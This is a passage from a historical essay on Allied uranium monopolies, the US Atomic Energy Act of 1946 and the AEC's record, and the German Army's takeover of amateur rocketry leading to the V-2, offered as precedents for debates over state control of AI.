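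The Walrus suspects that officials were also hiding some embarrassing transactions. Letters in the archives show that Canadian uranium went to the Soviet Union as early as 1943. Private dealers were supplying the country that the Allies later tried hardest to keep from getting ore, but the Canadian government had approved the sales. It could have stopped them by refusing permission, without owning Eldorado, so the sales support state control less strongly than they first appear to.

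Export licensing had already proved more useful than ownership in a bigger case. About 1,200 tons of rich Congo ore lay almost forgotten in a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. Pregel tried to buy it in the summer of 1942 and needed a license to send it to Canada for refining. Someone at the State Department thought the Army might be interested in the application, and within days the Army had the ore.

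The Staten Island ore mattered much more than ore from the Canadian mine, where flooding cut monthly output from 80,000 pounds of uranium oxide in August 1943 to under 19,000 in December. One account in Edwards's collection puts the Manhattan Project's total uranium at 18.9 million pounds, including 13.3 million from the Congo and 2.2 million from Eldorado. Eldorado's refinery was more important than its mine, because nobody else could process the Congo ore quickly.

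The government replaced LaBine as Eldorado's president in 1947, and under his successor the company became a very profitable supplier to the US Atomic Energy Commission, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. During the 1950s, private Canadian uranium companies had to sell through Eldorado. Its privatization began only in 1988.

### The miners and the Dene

Miners at Port Radium, as the Great Bear Lake site became known, died of lung cancer significantly more often than other Canadian men. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, attributes most of the excess deaths to radioactive gas products in mines that were badly ventilated and had no radiation protection programs.

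Dene people from around the lake never worked in the mine or mill, but some loaded and carried the ore. *Echoes of the Atomic Age* (Nikiforuk, 1998) reported that 14 of 30 Dene workers had died of cancer, and that the Canadian and American governments had known of the dangers of uranium extraction in the early 1940s. In 1998, members of the Déline Dene First Nation took a 106-page document titled *They Never Told Us These Things* to Ottawa, according to AMMSA's *Village widows wants govt attention*.

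The Canada-Déline Uranium Table (2005), a joint inquiry by the community and the federal government, reached a more cautious conclusion about the deaths. It estimated that the ore carriers received an average of 76 millisieverts of radiation a year, while their families' doses were close to natural background levels. Among 35 carriers, it predicted one or two cancer deaths from radiation, on top of the nine or ten that would normally occur. With so few people, no study could show which deaths the ore had caused.

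The inquiry supported the community on warnings, finding no evidence that anyone told the transport workers, Dene or not, what they were handling. It added that scientists then understood little about the long-term effects of low doses, and that no safety standard covered ore carriers. This only partly excuses the lack of warnings. Standards for radium refining dated from around 1930, so people in the industry knew the material could be harmful.

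The government owned the company and also wrote the rules for transporting radioactive material. From 1946 those rules applied to the ore, but they did not protect the people who carried it. A private owner might have been equally careless. The federal government finished cleaning up the site in 2008, according to *Port Radium*, a page from CIRNAC, the federal department for relations with Indigenous peoples.

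### The Combined Development Trust

Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust on June 13, 1944, to buy ore abroad. Its main task was to secure uranium and thorium outside American and British territory, the Dominions, India and Burma, according to a State Department note to a memorandum by David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Groves led the Trust, which reported to a committee of American, British and Canadian officials.

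Much of the Manhattan Project's work was secret even from Congress. The project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the Nuclear Museum. He spent the money on mineral rights and a worldwide intelligence survey of ore deposits.

The Trust's most important supplier was Union Minière, whose Congo mine had been closed since 1940. Under the memorandum attached to Spaak's 1944 letter, the Allies agreed to help the company get the materials it needed to reopen it. The Allies got most of the uranium. Belgium could reserve some ore for its own research and industry, but it could not use any to generate energy without American and British consent. In return, the two governments promised Belgium a fair part in any commercial power they produced from Congo ore.

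The Trust also sought thorium, because a reactor can turn it into a form of uranium that works in bombs. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Groves told the Allied committee in December 1945 that the Allies had secured full control of exports from the Indian state of Travancore, where mining of thorium-bearing sand had stopped while British officials negotiated. He also reported that Brazil had signed an agreement that July. In Portugal, he said, the Trust wanted all the uranium because the deposits were big enough to supply another country's experiments.

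Groves explained that the Trust meant to mine rich deposits as fast as possible. He hoped to exhaust the Congo mine within ten years, which would keep it from supplying a rival no matter who later controlled it. The committee reaffirmed a policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. But Groves reported that governments around the world were starting to nationalize uranium, so the Trust would increasingly have to bargain with states instead of mining companies.

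Another State Department document shows that the committee gave the Trust's uranium to the American weapons program during the war, although its British members pointed out that this left Britain without a reserve.

### What Groves expected

Gordin finds three forecasts that Groves made in late 1945 of how long the Soviet Union might take to build a bomb. Groves said about 10 years in September and 5 to 20 in October. In November he said 15 to 20, "more likely the latter", if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. Several physicists who had worked on the bomb guessed 5 or 6 years.

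Groves was confident partly because of the uranium monopoly, but he also had a low opinion of Soviet industry and engineers. War on the Rocks' *Industrial Hubris* attributes his 20-year forecast mainly to that low opinion, which suggests he was wrong partly because he underestimated Soviet industry.

The Soviet Union was at first severely short of uranium. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* (Medvedev, 2015) reports that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wanted 200 tonnes of uranium metal for his first two reactors and had 700 grams of powder. The government had ordered a mine at Taboshar, in Central Asia, where donkeys and camels carried the ore along mountain paths. In May 1943 the plant there was producing four tonnes of concentrate a year, only 40% of it uranium, and at that rate it would have needed more than a century to supply the two reactors.

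The secret police took over the uranium mines in late 1944 and put prisoners to work in them. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, reports that the police still counted only 430 tons of ore in the spring of 1945.

The Trust could not buy the deposits at Jáchymov, which the Red Army occupied in August 1945. In November, Czechoslovakia signed a secret treaty making the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium. Zeman thinks Soviet officials, whose spies had kept them well informed, may have modeled the treaty on the Allied agreement with Belgium. By 1948, nearly half of the 7,966 workers at Jáchymov were German prisoners of war. Czechoslovak prisoners, many of them political, worked there from 1949.

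The richest uranium deposits in Europe lay across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, though nobody knew it in August 1945. Several hundred thousand people worked in the eastern German mines between 1946 and 1990. Grosche, Kreuzer and colleagues followed 59,001 of the male miners and counted 2,388 deaths from lung cancer, not all of them due to radiation (*Lung cancer risk among German male uranium miners*, 2006).

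### Why the estimate failed

The Trust's 97% share covered only current output. For poorer ore, the December 1945 letter from Groves gives much lower shares.

| Type of supply | Share held by the Trust's group of nations | Who held the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Current output of producing countries | 97% | Not named |
| Large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon mine commercially | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
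| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more if cost didn't matter | 35%, in the United States and India | The Soviet Union and Argentina |

The last row turned out to matter most. Groves wrote that the Soviet Union probably couldn't use its ore unless it completely disregarded production costs, and Stalin was willing to do that. He could also take equipment from occupied countries and impose the hardship on his own population. Anyone trying to restrict a scarce input, whether uranium or the chips that AI needs, has to estimate how much a determined rival could produce if it spent almost without limit.

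American intelligence made a similar mistake for longer. In late 1946 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union large amounts of very pure calcium, which chemists could use to extract uranium metal. By January the shipments came to 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Each month's shipment was enough to produce about 60 tons of uranium.

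The CIA's analysts recognized that this pointed to two large reactors. But they trusted prewar geological surveys, from which they had calculated that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore to run them. As Steury describes, they also assumed that the lack of rich ore canceled out whatever the Soviets gained from German scientists or espionage. On August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the agency was still giving mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

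### How much delay scarcity imposed

The monopoly did not prevent a Soviet bomb, but historians generally think that the scarcity of uranium delayed it somewhat. Steury agrees that the lack of rich ore handicapped the Soviet project, and Gordin counts it among the main causes of delay, along with ruined industry and the needs of civilians. Mellor writes that it stalled the program in the first few years after the war, "but not for long". None of them estimates how many years it added.

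A rough comparison suggests that the delay after 1945 was short. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and according to Gordin no country has since built a bomb faster. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, so a Soviet program moving at the American pace would have finished in early 1949, about six months before the actual test. The delay could have been longer if, with enough uranium, the Soviets would have beaten the American time because they had spies and knew a bomb was possible. Plentiful ore might also have let Kurchatov build a reactor during the war, when he had scientists but almost no uranium.

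The Trust caused only part of this delay, since Soviet geologists had found little good ore before the war. It kept the Soviet Union from buying rich ore abroad, which probably mattered because the Soviets had been willing to buy Canadian uranium in 1943. Once they had the mines in Saxony and Jáchymov, however, they depended much less on foreign sellers.

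## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the government monopoly

While Groves was buying uranium abroad, Congress was deciding who could own atomic technology in the United States. Advocates of state control of AI probably cite the resulting Atomic Energy Act of 1946 more than any other precedent, and some have wanted to copy the commission it created. The Act mostly kept companies out of an industry that the government already owned. It differed from the takeovers of 1917 and 1918 because no private owner in 1946 had a plutonium reactor or an enrichment plant to lose.

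### What was private before the Act

Some of the earlier work had been private. University physicists did much of the first American research on nuclear fission, and a few inventors held patents. Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues obtained an American patent in 1940 on using slow neutrons to make radioactive materials. They spent years seeking payment for the government's use of it and received $300,000 in 1953.

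Companies had also run the wartime plants, but as contractors. According to the National Academies, the government built the large new facilities and the contractors employed the workers. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont was eager to leave after the war, and General Electric replaced it in 1946.

Farmers probably lost the most property. In 1942 the Army forced about 1,000 families off their land to build the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. So the case is much better evidence of how a state monopoly behaves than of how a government would take a working technology from a company.

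### Military or civilian control

Hardly anyone influential in 1945 wanted private companies to control atomic energy. The fight was over which part of the government should control it and how freely scientists could talk about their work.

The War Department drafted the first bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors. It proposed a part-time commission that would have sweeping powers and could include military officers. On October 3, 1945, President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Groves and two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, testified that only government control could prevent misuse.

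The Nuclear Museum says the vast majority of Manhattan Project scientists opposed the bill, though Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found it acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. Scientists at Oak Ridge thought the free exchange of research should resume now that the war was over, according to Y-12, one of the plants there. Those in Chicago enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, to argue against the bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the dispute turned scientists into political activists.

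Truman withdrew his support, and on December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put civilians in charge. Groves disliked its weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military. He also objected to full-time commissioners because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people (*The Manhattan Project*).

Groves failed to prevent civilian control, but he got much of what he wanted on secrecy. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had included a physicist on the atomic project. Congress then rewrote McMahon's section on the "dissemination" of information as one on its "control". The Senate passed the bill unanimously in June, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 in July, and Truman signed it on August 1.

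The U.S. Congress created a full-time Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. A military liaison committee could challenge the Commission's decisions through the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and the president decided any dispute. Only an active or retired Army or Navy officer could run the weapons division. The president had to approve weapons production at least once a year, and a joint congressional committee oversaw the Commission.

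### What Congress reserved to the government

The Commission owned all fissionable material and the large plants that made it, but Congress wanted independent research and told the Commission to distribute material for it in amounts too small for a weapon. North Carolina State College started a small research reactor in 1953 with uranium from the Commission.

The Act also appeared to allow licenses for commercial uses. Before issuing any, the Commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects of the new use, then wait 90 days. Congress told the Commission to refuse licenses that would foster a private monopoly, or to attach conditions to prevent one. Nobody had taken this precaution when the Navy helped found RCA.

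However, outside research, no license could cover an activity that produced fissionable material. The uranium reactors of the time made plutonium as they ran, so this clause ruled out a privately owned nuclear power station. Congress also prohibited American companies from producing the material abroad.

Congress left uranium mining in private hands. A mining company needed a license to transfer its ore, but only after removing it "from its place of deposit in nature". This wording later gave the Commission a reason not to regulate mine safety.

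The information rules went further than the property rules. Restricted data meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. The definition applied no matter who produced the data, so even the ideas of a physicist working alone without government money could be secret from the moment they were conceived. Lawyers call such information "born secret" for this reason. Anyone who disclosed restricted data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. Companies could not give an employee access to restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person.

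The government used this power against publishers. In 1950 the Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. In 1979, after the Commission's abolition, the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked, which the writer had compiled from public sources. It dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. The case suggests that the rule could delay the publication of an idea but was much less effective once several people had worked it out.

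Congress also banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the Commission. For inventions with civilian uses, the Commission could require the patent owner to license them for a reasonable royalty. These rules prevented the kind of patent deadlock that had delayed radio. Anyone who rejected the government's offer of compensation received half of it and could sue for more. Telephone company owners who rejected the government's offer in 1918 had received 75%.

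The Commission owned the industry but hired contractors to run most of it. General Electric operated Hanford, Union Carbide ran the plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Government contracts gave a few organizations experience that their competitors could not get, which helped decide which private companies would later dominate the industry. General Electric and Westinghouse, which built reactors for the Navy, became the two leading sellers of commercial nuclear plants.

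### How the monopoly ended

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010) attributes the 1954 reform mostly to the Cold War. The country didn't urgently need nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first and win influence abroad. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened technical data to industry and let companies own reactors under license. Under section 52, the government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies.

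Ten years later Congress ended that rule as well. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) replaced government ownership with government control over possession and use. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the change the most significant amendment to atomic energy law since 1954.

| What a private company could do | From 1946 | From 1954 | From 1964 |
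|---|---|---|---|
| Mine and sell uranium ore | Yes, with a license to transfer it | Yes, with a license to transfer it | Yes, with a license to transfer it |
| Own a power reactor | No | Yes, with a license | Yes, with a license |
| Own enriched uranium or plutonium | No | No, but could borrow it | Yes, with a license |
| Patent an invention useful only in weapons | No | No | No |
| Make atomic weapons on its own account | No | No | No |

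The 1954 Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation, conclude that one agency could not do all three properly.

In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which can produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's expert advisers reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The Commission then approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the company resolve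 the safety questions before operating the reactor. The Commission refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

The second episode concerned emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the water from a small model of a reactor core through a break and pumped in emergency coolant. About 90% of the coolant flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was nine inches long and differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that the existing plants were unsafe. But the Commission tried to keep the result from the public and even from the joint committee of Congress, because it feared delays in licensing and a loss of support for its breeder program. The public hearings that followed lasted 135 days.

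Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and another agency took over research and weapons. The NRC (2014) describes the reform as separating the regulator from the promoter. This was the critics' main demand, but President Nixon had also asked for a new agency during the energy crisis of 1973–74, one that could license plants faster.

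The first serious test of the new arrangement came in 1979, when about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted. The NRC had not anticipated that kind of accident. But the containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Walker and Wellock report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. This is decent evidence that licensing, with a strong engineering requirement, can protect the public from a dangerous plant that the state does not own.

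The government never gave up its nuclear weapons. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that they passed to the Department of Energy in 1977, and the department said in 2025 that the legacy of nuclear weapons had recently taken more than two-thirds of its budget. State control lasted 8 years for power reactors and 18 for their fuel, but has lasted 80 for bombs. Congress gave up control of reactors and fuel when it came to think licensing was enough, but kept control of bombs because private ownership of them would still have been intolerable. The ratchet effect doesn't explain this difference well.

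### Whether the monopoly kept the bomb from rivals

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb three years after the Act became law. The bomb was nearly a copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. The most important atomic spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British scientific mission. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the Nagasaki design. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

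The 1946 Act could not have stopped Fuchs, because he had handed over the design a year before it passed. But his case is evidence against the broader claim that a state will keep secrets that private owners would lose. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, a guarded government site where officials censored the mail. The British had assured the Americans that he was reliable. Historians commonly estimate that his information saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

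A company would have found it hard to investigate thousands of employees without the FBI, so defenders of state secrecy may be right that a commercial laboratory would probably have leaked more. But the FBI could investigate a private company's staff too, as the Act required for contractors and licensees.

The information rules had a stronger effect on Britain, an ally. At Quebec in 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to share atomic research. Most members of Congress, including McMahon, didn't know about the agreement when they voted to stop exchanges with other countries. The Act also barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The ministers wanted it partly for status and might have gone ahead even if cooperation had continued, but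 the Act made Britain repeat work its own scientists had helped do. Congress restored close cooperation on weapons in 1958.

The United States also proposed international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and license less dangerous activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and rejected inspection on the American terms, so the plan failed. The 1946 Act had allowed for such an agreement by providing that a later treaty would override any conflicting section. By 1953, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) recounts, President Eisenhower was offering to spread peaceful nuclear technology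 in return for promises not to seek the bomb. Without an international agreement, the US government could control atomic energy among Americans but had no authority over anyone else who learned to build the weapon.

### Weapons, fallout and experiments on people

When the Commission took over from the Army in January 1947, it probably had parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. State ownership didn't restrain this growth. The president both decided how many weapons the country needed and approved their production, and secrecy kept most outsiders from questioning the number. But state ownership wasn't the main cause of the growth, since a government that wanted that many warheads could have bought them from private manufacturers.

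The Commission carried out 100 atmospheric tests in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Radioactive iodine from them settled on pastures across the country and reached children through milk. Scientists later estimated that it would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, which is usually curable, over Americans' lifetimes. The range is wide because nobody measured most people's doses. In the Pacific, a hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

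The agency that ran the tests was also responsible for reassuring the public about them. Scientists outside the government disputed its assurances, and Walker and Wellock show that the argument led to stricter radiation limits from 1961. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory the Commission funded, raised similar objections about nuclear power plants. They claimed that 17,000 more Americans would develop cancer each year if everyone received the dose the rules allowed. Most radiation experts thought this estimate was far too high, and nearly all plants released only a small fraction of the limit. The Commission rejected the claim but proposed in 1971 to cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100.

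The Commission was also one of several government agencies that together sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, according to a committee that President Clinton appointed. Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to hurt anyone, but many subjects had not given meaningful consent. Doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, 17 of them before the Commission took over. In April 1947 a Commission official ordered staff not to release any document that mentioned human experiments and might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. From 1963 the Commission paid for experiments in Oregon and Washington in which researchers irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners.

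Uranium miners suffered more than the subjects of these experiments. The Commission was by far the largest customer for American uranium, so it could have refused uranium from badly ventilated mines. Instead it maintained that the Act gave it no authority over ore still in the ground. Hundreds of American uranium miners died of lung cancer, several times the expected number. In 1990 Congress apologized to miners and to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests, and the government has since paid more than $2 billion in compensation.

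This record strongly supports the critics of state control. Private companies have also poisoned workers and concealed it, but a government can normally investigate, fine or prosecute them. When the Commission caused harm, it was usually also the regulator responsible, and the law let it keep much of the evidence secret.

### What defenders of the monopoly can claim

No private person or company has ever built an atomic bomb. This is the best result defenders of the monopoly can cite, but it is hard to know how much the Act contributed to it. The wartime project had cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, so few private groups could have copied it. Stealing finished bomb material would have been easier, and controls on material directly address that danger.

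Those controls were imperfect. In 1965 the Commission found that a private processing plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for about 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Some officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel, but nobody has proved this. The government owned the uranium when it entered the plant, but this hadn't prevented the loss. The Commission responded with stricter accounting and inspection, which a licensing system can also require.

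American nuclear weapons have never detonated by accident, but they have come close. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One completed most of the steps needed to explode before a single low-voltage switch stopped it. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Engineers at the government's laboratories deserve credit for the safety devices that worked, but luck also helped prevent an accidental detonation.

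The 1946 Act also meant civilian custody to be a protection. The Commission held the bombs, and the armed forces received them only if the president ordered it, but he could do so as often as he liked. From Eisenhower's administration onward, the military held nearly every weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The services still could not use the weapons without the president's authority, direct or delegated, and no American officer has ever done so. The scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill won civilian control over the decision to use the bomb, but civilians kept possession of it for only a few years.

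### Whether the monopoly delayed nuclear power

Critics of the Act argue that it held back civilian nuclear energy. It did stop private companies from building power reactors until 1954, though some utility executives were interested in doing so. In 1953, industry witnesses told Congress that they could make no progress without access to secret data. Walker and Wellock agree that the limits on information thwarted commercial development.

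Companies' weak response after Congress removed the restrictions suggests that the delay was modest. By August 1955 only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build plants, even though the Commission was offering free research and a seven-year waiver of fuel charges. Coal and oil were much cheaper, and companies worried about accidents. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and a General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more coverage. Congress agreed to cover another $500 million.

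In 1962, eight years after the reform, the country had 14 power reactors operating or under construction, and none was commercially competitive. Orders began to grow only after General Electric offered in 1963 to build a plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money on it.

Other countries don't provide a clear comparison. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station in 1956, more than a year before the first full-scale American one. Both were government projects, and the British reactors also made plutonium for bombs. They show that the United States could have moved faster through more state investment rather than less state control.

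Without the ban, private research between 1946 and 1954 might have produced cheaper designs, but companies would still have depended heavily on the state for enriched uranium and results from government test reactors. The ban lasted eight years but probably delayed commercial nuclear power by much less.

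## The German Army and the amateur rocket societies

The German Army's rocket program weakens the case for state control more than the Atomic Energy Commission's record does. The Commission harmed people while managing a weapon that the government had already built, whereas the Army took up a technology that hobbyists hoped would carry people into space and made it into a missile that killed thousands.

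### The society and its test ground

About ten enthusiasts founded the Society for Space Travel, known by its German initials VfR, in a Breslau tavern in July 1927. The local court hesitated to register the name because German had no word for "space travel". The society planned to start with small projects and work up to spacecraft. At its peak it had between 700 and 1,000 members, during a craze that also produced rocket cars and a Fritz Lang film about a trip to the moon.

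Michael Neufeld, the leading historian of the German rocket program, pointed out in a 1990 article that the craze had a nationalist side. Rudolf Nebel, a former fighter pilot who became the society's secretary, promised that solving the rocket problem would restore Germany's standing in the world. He told some potential donors that the work served national defense.

In September 1930 Nebel opened a test ground at an abandoned ammunition depot in northern Berlin. Siebeneichner (2017), in *Die „Narren von Tegel“*, notes that the society got the site only with the Army's support. Money was always short. A manufacturer of hats and aluminum gave 500 marks a month, companies donated liquid oxygen and materials, and unemployed craftsmen worked in return for a free place to live. The group also collected donations at public demonstrations, according to Popular Science's *Was The V-2 A Nazi Weapon?*

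The society's first flight happened by accident in May 1931, when a rocket broke loose from its test stand and rose about 60 feet. By 1932 its best rockets reached a height of nearly a mile and a distance of about three miles, and the group had run about 270 engine tests and 87 flights.

The rocket that hit a police building in October 1931 broke two roof tiles. The police banned further experiments, then allowed them again three weeks later under new rules. A rocket could weigh no more than five kilograms with its fuel unless the amateurs had a special permit, and its engine had to pass three ground tests. They could launch only during working hours and never on windy days. These licensing rules dealt adequately with the danger that the amateurs posed to their neighbors.

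### What the Army wanted

The publicity around rockets caught the attention of Karl Becker, an artillery officer with a doctorate in engineering who ran the Army's ballistics and munitions section. In 1929 he had a subordinate review the published work on the subject. In December 1930 the Army approved the equivalent of $50,000 a year for rocket development, about 35 times what the hat manufacturer was giving the VfR.

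The Treaty of Versailles did not mention rockets, which made them attractive, but that can't be the whole explanation, because German officers and arms companies had been secretly breaking the treaty since 1919. As an artilleryman, Becker was also interested because a liquid-fuel rocket might carry more explosive than any shell and fly farther, without needing a massive barrel. Siebeneichner adds that accuracy was not a priority for these officers. They expected scattered hits to break the enemy's morale, and they thought of using the weapon against civilians more than against troops.

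Becker gave the job to Captain Walter Dornberger and told him that secrecy mattered most. Dornberger, who had no interest in flights to Venus, wanted to know how an engine's thrust changed as it burned, how much fuel it used each second, and how to keep it from melting.

The Army first tried to buy this knowledge. It contracted with an industrial gas company, whose engine and tanks were far too heavy, and secretly supported individual inventors without result. In the spring of 1932 Becker, Dornberger and a colleague visited the Berlin test ground in civilian clothes. They found many experiments but few reliable measurements, because the amateurs could not afford the instruments.

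### The demonstration and the hiring of von Braun

Without telling the society's board, Nebel agreed to launch a rocket from the Army's Kummersdorf range, south of Berlin, for 1,360 marks if it worked. Siebeneichner dates the test to June 1932, though Dornberger later remembered August. Nebel had promised a height of 3.5 kilometers, but the rocket reached about 600 meters and crashed.

Two days after the failure, the Army had plans for its own liquid-fuel test stand at Kummersdorf. Becker offered to support serious work, but only in secret and on Army property. Nebel rejected those terms.

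Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student who had helped with the demonstration, did accept. The range's cameras and tracking instruments had amazed him, and he hadn't known that some of them existed. He began working for the Army in the autumn of 1932, and it paid for his doctorate in physics. He later compared the amateurs' attitude to that of early aviators, who had tried to get money out of the military for their own purposes and worried little about whether this was moral.

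The spaceflight enthusiasts made rockets famous and trained some of the engineers, but Becker had a budget and a specification for a weapon almost two years before he hired any of them. John Lienhard of the University of Houston therefore understates the Army's role when, in a short essay, he credits the V-2, the missile that came out of this work, to the enthusiasts and their dreams rather than to "military vision". The most valuable thing Becker got from the society was probably von Braun. In an interview with HistoryNet, Neufeld calls him "indispensable" because few engineers were so good at managing.

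### Money, scandal and force

By the end of 1931 the Depression had cut the VfR's membership to about 300, and in 1932 its wealthier supporters stopped giving. Nebel then found a customer in the city of Magdeburg. One of the project's promoters believed that people live on the inside of a hollow sphere, and he wanted to prove it by shooting a rocket to the other side. In January 1933 Nebel signed a contract for 25,000 marks to launch a rocket with a man in it that June. After several failures the team managed one flight, without a passenger. The rocket left its rack almost horizontally and landed on its belly 1,000 feet away, and Nebel received 3,200 marks.

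The society's leaders were furious. They removed Nebel as secretary and tried to have him prosecuted, but failed. Willy Ley, the vice-president, later said that the district attorney was afraid to act because Nebel wore a swastika armband. In January 1934 the leaders gave up on the VfR and urged its members to join another association. The test ground closed that year when Nebel could not pay the city's bill of 1,600 marks for water from leaking taps. Some accounts treat the bill as a pretext, which it may have been, though a solvent society could have paid it.

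The VfR mostly ruined itself, and von Braun left it for money and equipment before Hitler took power. The Nazi government used force mainly to keep anything from replacing the VfR. It banned private rocket building and testing. Friedrich Sander, a fireworks maker who had sold rescue rockets to the Italian government, went to prison for four years for "negligent treason". In Hanover the Gestapo warned a young amateur named Albert Pullenberg about the ban. He kept experimenting until 1937, and by 1939 he was working for the Army.

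The government also censored writing about rockets. One newspaper editor remembered an order that all stories on rocket research had to pass a censor. The rule can't have covered everything, since magazines about space travel continued to appear, one of them until 1943. It probably applied to work with military uses. Nebel was a particular nuisance because he had circulated a leaflet advertising "rocket torpedoes". Neufeld dates the leaflet to 1934.

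The association that took in the VfR's members had one more chance to do research. In 1934 a member told a British enthusiast that the government had offered the association a large sum if the results stayed secret and belonged to the state. The association refused because it understood that the government wanted a weapon, and as far as anyone knows, it never tested a rocket. Amateurs could still refuse to work for the Army, but they could no longer do rocket research anywhere else.

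Several of the VfR's engineers worked on automatic pilots at the electrical company Siemens until the Army hired them, after it moved the program to Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937. Von Braun's team made the first successful launch of the V-2 there on October 3, 1942. The rocket was 46 feet tall, weighed 14 tons with its fuel, and had a range of about 200 miles.

### The people the V-2 killed

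German units launched about 3,200 V-2s between September 1944 and March 1945, mostly at London and Antwerp. The missiles killed roughly 5,000 people, including 567 in a cinema in Antwerp.

More people died building the missiles than in attacks with them. After British bombers attacked Peenemünde in August 1943, the government moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany. A state-owned company assembled the missiles, and the SS supplied prisoners from the Dora camp, later the center of the Mittelbau camp system. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes how prisoners slept in the tunnels beside the blasting, worked 12-hour shifts, had little water, and used oil barrels as toilets. Registered deaths rose from 5 in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944. In June 1944 the company told its German workers in writing to stop beating and stabbing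 the prisoners.

More than 20,000 people died at Mittelbau, including more than 8,000 during the evacuations of April 1945. Smithsonian magazine's *Wernher von Braun's V-2 Rocket* gives a lower figure of at least 10,000. Not all of these deaths resulted from work on the V-2, because most prisoners dug tunnels and built roads for other projects. In March 1945, fewer than 6,000 of the 40,000 prisoners in the main camp and its subcamps worked on production.

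A narrower count still gives the same result. In its first seven months Dora existed only to turn the tunnels into a V-2 factory, and by April 1944 nearly 6,000 of its prisoners had died or been sent away dying, already more than the missiles killed. Physics Today's *Von Braun* also concludes that the V-2 killed more of the slave laborers who built it than enemy civilians.

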